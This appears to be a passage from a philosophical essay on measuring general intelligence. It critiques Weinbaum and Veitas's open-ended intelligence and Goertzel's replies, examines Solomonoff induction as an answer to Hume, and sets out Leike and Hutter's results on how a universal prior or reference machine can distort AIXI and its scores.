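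Weinbaum and Veitas's comparison with a self-modifying program weakens their case. The computer executes the program by rules that never change, and those rules are a fixed law that covers every future version of the code. They also claim that nobody can deduce the outcome of individuation beforehand, or infer it from similar cases, because each incompatibility is unique. But a self-modifying program does the same thing every time it starts from the same code and data with no outside input. Its outcome is therefore determined, even if it is hard to predict because there may be no quicker way to find it than to run the program.

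The example of two people arguing raises a different difficulty, since both already have a language, convictions and a wish to persuade. Weinbaum and Veitas answer that each person formed in the same way from simpler elements, which themselves formed from still simpler ones. They describe a hierarchy of levels, or strata, in which the assemblages of one level are the agents of the next. At any one level, though, their account starts with individuals that already exist, and they concede that calling these individuals "given" is a simplification.

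Weinbaum and Veitas's model of individuation explicitly assumes a varied population of agents, an initial probability for each interaction, and a rule by which agents whose states are already correlated interact more often. They compare the rule to Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when the neurons fire together. The rule makes clusters that arise by chance grow more distinct and persist. They call it a tendency to form habits and quote Deleuze's remark, in a book on Hume, that we are nothing but habits. They later say that this tendency is not given in advance but is itself an outcome of individuation. But in the model it has to be present from the start, because otherwise chance clusters would dissolve as easily as they formed. The model therefore still assumes Hume's custom, though in the network rather than in the mind.

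Nor do they give up observer-independence entirely. An assemblage, they write, has an individuality that depends on the relations among its elements and not on an external observer. They deny that the environment is complete before the agent exists, but on this point they agree with the realist that there is a fact about which individuals exist, whoever describes them. (They also say that an observer and the thing observed form a new assemblage, and don't explain how the two statements fit together.)

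Weinbaum and Veitas also draw on the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's distinction between a thing's properties, which are more or less fixed, and its capacities, which depend on what it interacts with and cannot be listed completely. They say the usual approach treats general intelligence as a property, while they treat it as a capacity. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) calls the view they reject, that intelligence is a fixed, real property, "realism", which is different from realism about the environment. Υ fits neither description well. It measures something relational, because it adds up what an agent would achieve in its encounters with many environments, but the set of encounters is fixed in advance.

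### Values that emerge

The enactive approach, a school of cognitive science on which Weinbaum and Veitas draw, holds that a living system's goals are not given, and that it generates its own values by maintaining itself. Food matters to a bacterium because the bacterium would die without it. Weinbaum and Veitas think this still takes one value as given from the start, the preservation of identity, and they reject that assumption. On their account, sense-making comes before there is an identity to preserve, and it includes disintegration as well as growth.

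Weinbaum and Veitas describe values as products of individuation that may at first conflict. In their example, several vendors in a market sell the same good, and buyers and sellers in different corners agree on very different prices. As news of the prices spreads, the differences shrink until the good has roughly a single price. Once a value has settled, it can guide behaviour. Body temperature shows this more clearly, because an animal that regulates it will look for shade or grow a thicker coat. They say an identity is no more than a set of variables that stay within certain ranges.

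The market example shows that a price can emerge without anyone setting it, but not that values can emerge where there were none, because the sellers already wanted money and the buyers already wanted the good. Weinbaum and Veitas can again point to a lower level, at which human wants took shape through evolution and upbringing. But they give no example in which we can watch a first value emerge where there were none. They call whatever comes before the first value "proto-values" and say little more about it.

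### What the proposed measure measures

Weinbaum and Veitas do propose a measure of open-ended intelligence. For a population P of interacting agents, it is

Int(P) = F(I(P), OC(P))

Here I is integration, OC is operational complexity, and F is a function that combines them. All three may change over time. The idea is that a population isn't intelligent if its members ignore each other or all do the same thing, so the measure should be higher when members coordinate but remain distinct.

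Both ingredients rest on entropy, written H, which measures in bits how uncertain a state is. Someone who is equally likely to answer yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. Integration, which they adapt from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole population:

I(P) = H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … − H(P)

If the members are independent, the two amounts are equal and I is zero. The more their states depend on each other, the larger I becomes.

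Operational complexity is based on mutual information, the number of bits that the state of one group gives about the state of another. The calculation starts with the mutual information between one member and the rest of the population, averaged over all members. It then finds the same average for groups of two, groups of three, and so on up to half the population. Operational complexity is the sum of these averages.

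For the arguing pair, suppose each person answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely overall. Two people can be split in only one way, so OC is the mutual information between them, and I has the same value. Both quantities are 0 if the two people answer independently and 1 bit if they always agree. Both are also 1 bit if they always contradict each other, because either person's answer still reveals the other's, so the measure can't distinguish a pair who have settled all their differences from a pair who have settled none.

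With four people, I and OC can differ:

| How the four people answer | I | OC |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 0 | 0 |
| Two couples, each couple always agreeing, independent of the other couple | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four always the same | 3 | 2 |

The first row contradicts the paper's main text, in which independent agents have the highest operational complexity (OC). The main text describes OC as the number of distinct behaviours the whole system can show. The entropy H(P) would fit that description, since it is 4 bits for the independent group, 2 for the couples and 1 for the group that always agrees. The formula in the appendix instead measures how much information the parts carry about each other, which is zero for independent agents.

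Weinbaum and Veitas don't specify F, and without it the formula can't rank the groups in the other two rows. If F adds I and OC, the unanimous group scores 5 and the couples score 4.33, although Weinbaum and Veitas consider extreme uniformity unintelligent. If F gives OC more than three times the weight of I, the couples come first. OC alone already ranks the groups as Weinbaum and Veitas would like, so it is not obvious what I contributes. Whoever chooses F has the same influence on the ranking as an evaluator who weights environments.

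Even with F in place, somebody applying the formula would have to decide who belongs to the population, which of their states count and how long to watch them. Weinbaum and Veitas assume in the appendix that the population is isolated, but they say in the main text that living things keep individuating because they are open to their surroundings. Mutual information also doesn't prove that two things interact. If two radios are tuned to the same station, a listener can tell exactly what one is playing by hearing the other, though neither radio affects the other. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge part of this, noting that the measure doesn't show whether information flows in both directions, that it leaves out what signals mean to human decision-makers, and that it isn't clear whether individuation can be quantified in general. Their measure is a way to detect that some parts of a system depend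 on each other more than on the rest. It doesn't compare how well two systems cope with anything, so it can't replace Υ, and they present their concept as a complement to the usual one.

### Goertzel's replies

The best-known researcher to take up the idea is Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog project to build general AI. Since 1991 he had defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), he recalls that Weinbaum's 2018 doctoral thesis made him reconsider his "fixation" on goals. The thesis matched his own experience of redefining or dropping goals while pursuing them. He calls the theory partly impressionistic and not fully rigorous. He wants Hyperon, the current version of OpenCog, to both achieve complex goals and be open-ended.

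Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, had already tried to keep both. He says there that intelligence is open-ended and that no single number captures it, but that one can still measure aspects of it, including skill at achieving goals. For that aspect he generalises Υ. In his "pragmatic general intelligence", goals are separate from environments and have weights of their own. Without a factor for the time-scale that suits each goal, the score is

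Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g)

where ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent is expected to achieve g there. The robot with a weight of 3/4 on left turns is a tiny instance. The formula meets the universal-goal argument by making the weights explicit, so that anyone who disagrees can substitute others. It does nothing for the complaint that goals have an origin, since the agent receives each goal as an input.

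Goertzel's fullest discussion is in a later essay, *Open-Ended Motivations*, where he describes open-ended intelligence as the ability to keep a system in existence as an individual while enabling it to become something beyond what it currently is. He thinks the concept can't be completely formalised, but he offers a rough version. An observer O picks out a system and then a chain of successors, each of which O recognises as a continuation of the one before. The more complex the chain's environment and its interactions with that environment, the more intelligent the chain is. O doesn't have to be a person or have any purposes, but there is no chain to score without O. Weinbaum and Veitas wanted individuality to rest on a system's internal relations, whereas this version makes it relative to the observer who identifies the system. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) similarly define open-endedness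 with respect to a human observer in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*.

Goertzel also reintroduces a goal by saying that the core goal of every open-ended intelligence is to maintain its individuation and transcend itself. He accepts that these two aims contradict each other. He infers that no such intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, as a superintelligence does in a well-known thought experiment, because this would destroy its own individuality. He grants that a paperclip maximiser might still be possible and would class it as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb. Relabelling the machine would not make it any less capable or dangerous.

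### Later uses and parallel arguments

The 2015 paper ended with a call for a simulation of individuation. Veitas, its second author, took this up in his doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019), in which he set out to devise a computational model of how an open cognitive system individuates.

Engineers have since borrowed the vocabulary for a different purpose. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes MetaMo, a scheme for regulating an agent's motives, which places two "overgoals" above the ordinary goals. Individuation makes the agent cautious, so that it keeps a coherent identity and respects safety limits, and transcendence makes it explore and revise itself. This may be a sensible way to balance caution against curiosity, but designers supply both overgoals in advance. MetaMo also uses "individuation"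 to mean protecting an individual that already exists, rather than the process that forms one. Weinbaum and Veitas refused to make that protection a basic value.

Weinbaum and Veitas use the term very broadly, allowing that galaxies, rivers and even wars show some intelligence, though usually only a little. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026), which applies Simondon to people's conversations with language models, is more careful and warns that not every exchange is individuation in his strict sense. The warning also matters for the arguing pair, because a concept that covers every quarrel and every river does little to distinguish intelligence from other things.

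Other researchers have raised parts of the objection by considering practical cases. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that Legg and Hutter's definition is harder to apply where there is no well-defined environment, goal or reward, as with systems that generate images or videos. Adding a user who rates each picture would provide a goal, but that goal would come from the user. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that current AI systems, including those that prove theorems and carry out long research tasks, are structurally limited by the representational frame within which they work. This is close to the claim that forming a problem comes before solving it.

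Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, agree that a fixed purpose limits what a system can achieve, but they draw the opposite lesson from Kant. They argue that a system with no framework prior to experience stays "blind", so designers should build one in, together with a standing directive to construct new purposes whenever the old ones are exhausted. The system therefore still has a goal given by its designers, which is to form new goals.

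They also claim that no system with a fixed description of its states, a fixed rule for moving between them and a fixed starting point can generate a history that contains irreducibly new information. For a deterministic system, this follows from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, since the rule, the starting point and the number of steps make up a program that prints the history. It doesn't follow for fixed laws in general, because an environment that tosses a fair coin at every step obeys one short, unchanging law, but its history will almost certainly have no short description. Hegelich and colleagues add that connecting finitely many finite agents doesn't remove this mathematical limit, and that a collective needs a lasting external memory to go beyond it. Weinbaum and Veitas expected interacting populations to form new levels of intelligence without end, and did not mention this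 requirement.

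## Solomonoff induction as an answer to Hume

Weinbaum and Veitas objected that AIXI has a prior before it has any experience. Hutter took that prior from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964 as part of a general method for predicting the next item in a sequence. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits Solomonoff with a "perfect" theory of induction, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that he solved the problem Hume raised. Solomonoff's predictor observes but does not act, so it shows how far experience can correct a prior under the easiest conditions.

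### Weighting programs instead of sequences

A binary sequence can record whether a tram runs each morning, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Equal weights on all possible sequences make learning impossible, so Solomonoff instead gives weight to the programs that could print the sequence. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). The predictor drops every program whose output contradicts the record. The probability it gives to a 1 tomorrow is the share of the remaining weight on programs that print a 1 next.

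A miniature version has only four programs, with invented lengths:

| What the program prints | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A tram every morning | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| A tram every other morning | 4 bits | 1/16 |
| Six mornings with a tram, one without, and so on | 6 bits | 1/64 |
| Five mornings with a tram, then never again | 7 bits | 1/128 |

Five mornings with a tram rule out only the second program. The others have weights in the ratio 16 : 2 : 1, and only the last prints a 0 for the sixth morning, so the probability of a tram is 18/19, or about 95%. The tram runs, and the probability for the seventh morning is 16/18, or about 89%, because the six-day timetable predicts a rest. If the tram runs again, only the first program is left, and the miniature predictor gives its next prediction a probability of 1. The full method never reaches a probability of 1, because infinitely many programs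 fit any finite record and then make different predictions about what comes next.

Rathmanner and Hutter trace the rule of keeping every program that fits to Epicurus, who advised keeping all theories consistent with the data. They trace the lower weight of long programs to Occam's razor. They also derive the weights from coin tosses. If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular three-bit program is 1/8, which is its weight. The method's probability for a record x, written M(x), is therefore the chance that the reference machine prints something beginning with x when its input is coin tosses. Rathmanner and Hutter find it striking that this procedure favours simple records even though it treats all bits alike, and they call this a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

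Hypotheses can also be laws with chance in them, such as "the tram runs with probability 0.9". No record refutes such a law outright, so the predictor multiplies its weight by the probability it gave to what happened. If ν (nu) stands for any computable law, the predictor's probability for the record x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

and its probability for a 1 tomorrow is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the record with a 1 added. ξ and M agree up to a constant factor.

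### The convergence theorem

Suppose that the true law μ is computable. Then μ is one of the laws in the sum, and since no term is negative,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

for every record x. The rest of the proof measures the cost of a prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave the tram 1/2 pays 1 bit when it runs, and one who gave it 1/8 pays 3 bits. Over the whole record the costs add up to −log₂ ξ(x). By the inequality above, this is at most K(μ) bits more than the cost paid by somebody who knew μ from the start, however long the record is.

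This limits how often the predictor can be wrong. By a standard inequality of information theory, a forecaster whose probability for a 1 differs from the true one by d pays an average excess of at least 2d²/ln 2 bits for it. The total excess is at most K(μ) bits, so

Σ E[(ξ(1 | record) − μ(1 | record))²] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

where the sum runs over all future steps and E is the average over the records that μ could produce. Rathmanner and Hutter print the bound without the division by 2, because they add the errors on both symbols, and with an extra constant, because they state it for M.

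If the shortest description of the true law takes 100 bits, the right-hand side is 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 34.7. On average, the total squared error over an infinite future can't exceed this. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor can be that far off on at most about 3,470 mornings. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25, which lowers the limit to about 139 mornings.

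The theorem doesn't determine when those mornings come. Suppose the tram runs for 10,000 mornings and then stops for good. A short program prints this sequence, so the bound applies, but on morning 10,001 the predictor will give a tram a probability close to 1. It will be wrong that day and probably for some days afterwards, until the laws that predicted a stop outweigh the rest.

### The case that this answers Hume

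Rathmanner and Hutter say that Solomonoff solved the problem of how to reason inductively in roughly the sense that classical logic solves the problem of how to reason deductively. In their comparison, the prior takes the place of the axioms. Logic doesn't prove its axioms, and Rathmanner and Hutter likewise don't try to prove that the future resembles the past.

They also treat the uniformity of nature as a matter of degree. After a record x of n steps, the remaining expected error (by a slightly different measure) is at most about (K(μ | x) + K(n)) · ln 2, where K(μ | x) is the number of bits needed to describe the true law to someone who already has the record. Their example is a sequence that repeats one complicated image of a million bits. The bound starts at around 700,000 but is very small after one copy of the image, because "print that again" describes the rest of the sequence. If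 the future were quite unlike the past, K(μ | x) would stay large and the bound would be weak.

Much of the argument that Solomonoff induction answers Hume concerns universal laws, such as "all ravens are black". Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession says that after s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 black ravens and no others, the next one is black with probability 1,001/1,002. But the rule comes from a prior that spreads belief evenly over every possible share of black ravens from 0% to 100%, which gives each exact share, including 100%, a probability of zero. Evidence can't raise a probability of zero. Someone who follows the rule and has seen a million ravens, all black, therefore expects the next to be black but is certain that not all ravens are black.

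If there are infinitely many ravens, a uniform prior over the share that are black gives the law "all ravens are black" zero probability, however many black ravens are seen. Patrick Maher tried to avoid this by assuming that there are finitely many ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that in a population of a million, seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, gives the law a probability of only 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%. Another repair puts half of the prior on the hypothesis that exactly 100% of ravens are black. The law then has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n black ravens, which is 99% after a hundred, but this prior was chosen to confirm that law and couldn't confirm "exactly half of all ravens are black". Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every share that a program can compute, so nobody has to choose which shares get extra weight. If the observations come from any computable process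 that never produces a non-black raven, the probability of the law tends to 1, even if there are infinitely many ravens.

The ravens also raise a well-known paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white sock is an instance of the second sentence, so it seems to support the first. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this but answer that the support is tiny. Suppose that a world contains 100 ravens and 800,000 non-black things that aren't ravens, and that the only rival hypothesis is that half of the ravens are white. Picking a raven at random and finding it black doubles the odds that all ravens are black. Picking a non-black thing at random and finding that it isn't a raven multiplies those odds by 800,050/800,000, an increase of about 0.006%.

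Seeing a black raven can even count against the law that all ravens are black. I. J. Good described two possible worlds, each with a million other birds. One also has 100 black ravens, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. If the two worlds start out equally likely and a bird picked at random is a black raven, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50% to about 9%, because black ravens are ten times as common in the world with the white raven. What an observation supports therefore depends on the rival hypotheses and on how the observation was made. Rathmanner and Hutter believe that Solomonoff's method would assign the right degrees of support, but they say that nobody has shown this rigorously.

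The method also has a counterintuitive consequence. After n black ravens in a row, the probability of an exception is roughly 2^(−K(n)), so it is higher when n has a short description. A white raven is therefore slightly more probable after exactly 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093. The miniature tram predictor behaved the same way when its confidence dropped after six mornings. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by pointing out that these peaks in probability are small, that their total is bounded, and that people rarely know exactly how many ravens they have seen.

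The convergence theorem is a demonstrative argument, one of the two kinds Hume allowed, because it is mathematics and holds whatever the world is like. It shows only that if the law is computable, the total error is finite, and whether the law is computable is a matter of fact. This is still progress, because "some program describes what happens" is a much weaker premise than "tomorrow will be like yesterday", and it allows trees to flourish in December if they do so by rule. But the theorem doesn't give Hume the reason he asked for to expect nourishment from the next loaf, because the total error can be finite even if tomorrow's prediction is wrong.

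### If no program describes the world

Legg and Hutter appealed to physics to defend the assumption that environments are computable. Rathmanner and Hutter add an argument that works even if physics turns out not to be computable. A coin's chance of heads could be a number that no program can compute, yet Laplace's rule, a very simple computable method, learns to predict such a coin well. Solomonoff's predictor does almost as well as any computable method that mixes hypotheses, with an extra error that depends only on the method's complexity, so it also learns to predict the coin.

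Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, a chapter critical of the whole approach, finds it more promising to defend Solomonoff's predictor by comparing it with computable methods than by assuming that nature is computable. He regards that assumption as an inductive one like any other, and hard to evaluate. It is more plausible that the methods people can use are computable. The inequality behind the convergence theorem holds for every sequence of observations, whatever produced it, so the predictor's log loss never exceeds that of a computable rival by more than a fixed number of bits. If any program can predict the world, Solomonoff's predictor therefore can too. Hans Reichenbach had tried to vindicate induction in this way, by arguing that it succeeds wherever any method would.

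However, Solomonoff's predictor isn't computable, and an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no computable predictor could do its job. Suppose someone claims to have a program that eventually predicts every computable sequence. A tram company runs a copy every evening. If the program gives a probability above one half to a tram running the next day, the company cancels the tram. Otherwise, the tram runs. The timetable is computable because the program is, yet the program never gives a probability above one half to what actually happens. The company's rule is a fixed law that doesn't depend on who is watching, and a newcomer using another prediction method might find the rule quite easy to learn.

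Solomonoff's predictor avoids defeat because the tram company can't run it. In Leonid Levin's later, rigorous version, the hypotheses include programs that may get stuck and print nothing more, and a computation can approach the predictor's probability for any record from below. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computation can approach these ratios from below. A computation can still settle on the right value, but its estimates may rise and fall on the way, and the user can't tell how close they are. The user therefore has to stop at some point and act on the current estimate. If the stopping rule is computable, so are the resulting predictions, and the tram company can defeat them. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

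Rathmanner and Hutter call Solomonoff induction a gold standard. They compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching every line of play to the end. No machine can do this, but Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching a small part of the tree. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of reference machine and limits on computing time. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor. The comparison with chess fails here because the rules of chess determine what perfect play is, while Solomonoff's ideal changes with the reference machine.

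### The invariance constant

The shortest program for a law may be shorter on one machine than on another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Any universal machine A can run programs written for another universal machine B if it first reads a translator, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of the translator and doesn't depend on x. If a change of machine lengthens the description of a law from 100 to 200 bits, the bound on the total squared error rises from 34.7 to 69.3. It is still finite, and the predictor still converges.

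But suppose only two laws have short programs on machines A and B. On machine A, "a tram every morning" takes 3 bits and "a tram for 1,000 mornings, then never again" takes 20. On machine B the lengths are swapped. After 1,000 mornings with a tram, both laws fit the record, so the odds between them haven't changed. A predictor based on machine A gives odds of 2^17 to 1, or about 131,000 to 1, that the tram will run tomorrow, while one based on machine B gives the same odds that it won't, even though both have had the same experience. If the tram runs, the law that B's predictor gave more weight is refuted, and the two predictors agree from then on.

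In this example the wrong machine causes one bad mistake. A more perverse machine could have short programs for stopping on many different dates and cause a mistake on each of them, though the constant c limits the total size of the mistakes. That limit is reassuring over an endless run of predictions, but it doesn't help much someone who needs to know about tomorrow.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that machine B is unnatural because it makes an odd law look simple. They suggest counting a machine as natural if it has a short translator to and from some machine that everybody accepts, but they admit that no such machine has been agreed on and that looking for the most natural one is circular. They also recommend starting the predictor on a long record, and argue that if it first reads everything science already knows, the choice of machine will hardly affect what it predicts next.

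This second reply depends on choosing the machine before the record. As Sterkenburg explains, if we fix two machines and let the record grow, the difference per symbol between the complexities they assign shrinks to zero. If we fix the record and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. For example, a machine could have a very short program that prints the whole of present science followed by nonsense. We would call that machine rigged, but the record alone doesn't show that it is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that advocates can't combine their answers to the two main objections. They answer the objection that the method depends on the machine by saying that different machines converge as data accumulate, and the objection that nobody can compute it by saying that one can use approximations. But computable approximations based on different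 machines don't always converge.

### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

The predictor gives more weight to short programs before it receives any data, so it can't have learned this bias from its own record. The no-free-lunch theorems show why some such bias is necessary. Every learning algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible data sets with equal weight, as happened with the tram sequences. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that equal weights are absurd, since our world is full of structure and everyone relies on it. The world surely is structured, but we know this from experience, so using it to justify the prior would be the circular argument that Hume described. They mention this criticism themselves when they discuss a similar assumption by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell.

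Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, think the theorems are often taken to prove too much. A procedure whose only input is data must have a built-in bias, and no such bias is justified in every situation. But many standard algorithms also take a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user chooses. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to that model, because it does about as well as the model allows. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise finds a model-relative justification for preferring simplicity, but no absolute one. Solomonoff's theorem also gives a model-relative justification. Its model, the set of all computable laws, is enormous, which makes the result impressive, but the user still has to choose it.

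The theorem also doesn't require giving simpler programs more weight. Sterkenburg points out that the predictor is reliable because ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), where w is the weight of the true law, and this inequality holds for any weights above zero. We could shuffle the weights of the four tram programs, giving 1/8 to the one that stops after five mornings, and the predictor would still converge on whichever program is true, though at a different speed.

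He makes a similar point about deriving Occam's razor from coin tosses. The derivation uses a fair coin, but other random inputs, such as a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9, produce the same family of predictors. With that coin, a program of ten 1s has a weight of about 0.35 and a program of three 0s has a weight of 0.001, so shorter programs no longer always get more weight. Weights on an infinite list must shrink towards zero to add up to 1, so any prior must give almost no weight to nearly all hypotheses, but the mathematics doesn't determine which hypotheses should get the most.

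Solomonoff made Hume's idea of custom precise. He replaced an unexplained tendency to expect repetition with an exact rule that can also detect much subtler patterns, and he proved that anyone who follows this rule will do well in any computable world. He didn't derive the rule from experience, and Hume never thought anyone could.

### When the learner acts

New observations correct a predictor with a strange prior, because it sees what happens regardless of what it predicted. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief about some other action can last forever.

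Jan Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that has this effect, which they call the dogmatic prior. Suppose a newcomer takes tram 4 to work every morning, and that this is worth 0.3 to her on a scale where 0 is the worst possible future and 1 is the best. Tram 7 would be worth 0.8. She is 99% sure, however, that if she ever takes another tram she will get zero reward from then on. With the remaining 1% she believes that the city is normal. Even if a normal city gave her the best possible future for changing trams, the change would be worth at most

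0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

She keeps taking tram 4, since 0.3 is more than 0.01. By her own beliefs this is the right decision.

Further experience on tram 4 doesn't change her belief, because the terrible city and the normal city give her exactly the same observations as long as she takes it. Each morning multiplies the weights of both by the same factor, so the odds are still 99 to 1 after ten years. She could test the belief only by taking another tram, which the belief prevents her from doing. She would change trams only if she came to expect less than 0.01 from tram 4.

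Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to AIXI with any computable policy in place of tram 4. They start from an ordinary universal prior and define an environment that matches its predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They mix this environment with the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, so if ε is 0.01, the environment has about 99% of the weight. The mixture is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps positive weight. With this prior, AIXI follows the policy for as long as the policy's expected reward under the ordinary prior stays above ε.

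In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each symbol it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third symbol right, while guessing by coin toss would get half right. The same prior can keep AIXI on a mediocre slot machine forever, as long as the machine pays something.

AIXI keeps learning in these cases. Its estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth, as Solomonoff's predictions do. But its estimates of what would have happened if it had acted differently are not guaranteed to converge, and it needs those to choose well.

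The invariance constant therefore no longer gives any protection. Leike and Hutter calculate that for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, a translator of 7 bits is enough to run ordinary programs on the bad machine. Those 7 extra bits raise the bound on a predictor's total squared error by about 2.4, but they can leave an agent with a permanently poor future instead of a good one.

A prior can also leave AIXI with no preference among actions. Leike and Hutter describe a machine for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps, on which every program begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions, one bit per step. All the scramblings have equal weight, so every course of action has the same expected reward.

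### Υ under another reference machine

The evaluator's weights in Υ also come from a reference machine, so what an unlucky choice does to an agent, it can do to a score. Leike and Hutter prove three results, for a version of Υ that gives less weight to later rewards:

- Whichever machine the evaluator uses, there is another machine such that an AIXI built with it scores as close to the minimum of Υ as we like.
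- For every AIXI, there is a machine the evaluator could use that gives it a score close to 0, while the best agents score close to 1.
- For every computable policy, there is a machine the evaluator could use that gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like.

The last result includes the policy of doing nothing.

AIXI must begin with some action, say a step to the left. Suppose the evaluator gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which stepping left at the start leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores less than 0.001, while every agent that begins differently scores more than 0.999, even one that acts at random afterwards. This is one of the two HeavenHell environments. In Υ, the other one normally offsets it, but only because ordinary machines give the two similar weights.

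In the coin game, the learner did best whatever the weights, but no policy does so across all computable environments. Hutter's proof that no policy matches AIXI in every environment and beats it in some seemed to offer a similar guarantee, but Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every policy. If two policies act differently after some history, a computable environment can lead both through that history, then reward either policy's next action forever and punish any other. So neither policy can do at least as well as the other in all environments. The learner always did best in the coin game because the game excluded these environments.

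Changing the reference machine can reverse the order of any two computable policies that would ever behave differently towards the same environment. This is a stronger dependence on convention than that of length on the choice of unit, which nobody takes to make length subjective. Changing from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so the taller of two people remains the taller.

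### Natural machines and forced exploration

These results would matter less if there were a good reason to exclude the bad machines. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one. He imagined universal machines simulating one another, with shorter translators making a simulation more likely, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged. Such a distribution would have provided a way to identify natural machines without choosing a starting point, but none exists.

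Rathmanner and Hutter suggest requiring short translators, but this only moves the choice to the machine at the other end of the translation. It may also fail to exclude dogmatic machines. The translator from the dogmatic machine to an ordinary one needs only a few bits, and the length of the reverse translator depends mainly on the complexity of the ordinary machine, the enforced policy and the number ε. The requirement therefore excludes complicated dogmas better than simple ones such as "do nothing". Sterkenburg wrote in 2026 that the choice of machine is still widely seen as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory. He says there may be good arguments for a particular machine, but that they would have to come from outside the theory, which supports all machines equally.

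Another approach is to keep the prior and make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's difficulty to its valuing early rewards. It has to seek reward before it has learned much, so it relies on its prior, which then determines what it goes on to learn. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from 2013, adds periods of exploration beyond what AIXI would do, so it would eventually try tram 7. In every computable environment, the time-averaged gap between its expected future reward and the best it could still get shrinks to zero, whichever reference machine it uses.

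BayesExp would also try everything else, including, as Leike and Hutter note, actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Its guarantee compares the agent only with the best that is still possible from its current situation, so an agent that has walked into an inescapable pit with no rewards satisfies it perfectly. Exploration thus removes the dependence on the prior by accepting risks that a sensible newcomer would refuse. To know which experiments to refuse, the newcomer needs some knowledge that didn't come from trying them.

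### What experience cannot correct

Solomonoff's theorem supports a qualified version of the experience assumption for a predictor in a computable world. The predictor needs a prior, but almost any prior will do, because its influence on the predictions eventually fades. An agent's prior also affects its actions, and therefore which observations it will ever make. For example, a newcomer who learns about a city only by riding tram 4 may be right about everything she has learned, but her prior settled before she arrived whether she would ever learn about tram 7. An agent that does well in many environments therefore owes its success partly to expectations that its experience has never tested.

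Leike and Hutter's results count against the claim that Υ is objective. The environments are still independent of the observer, and evaluators would agree on how much reward an agent earns in each. But they disagree about how much each environment should count, and no evidence about the agent or the environments can settle that. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they think it may still serve as a gold standard. An agent's score is definite once the reference machine is specified, so two laboratories that use the same machine can compare their agents. They can only conclude that one agent is more intelligent relative to that machine.

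## Wang's and Bennett's definitions relative to the system itself

If every score is relative to something, we can ask what that should be or look for a measure that avoids the problem. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, makes truth relative to the reasoning system's experience. Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, thinks the relativity comes from treating intelligence as a property of software, and that we can restore objectivity by describing software, body and world together.

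### Too little knowledge and too little time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The definition dates from his 1995 doctoral thesis. A system works under these conditions if it is finite, if new tasks can arrive at any moment and lose value if delayed, and if nobody restricts what it may be told or asked. For example, a newcomer to a city meets all three conditions. She can't remember every street, she has to decide whether to take a tram before it leaves, and a stranger may ask her something she has never considered.

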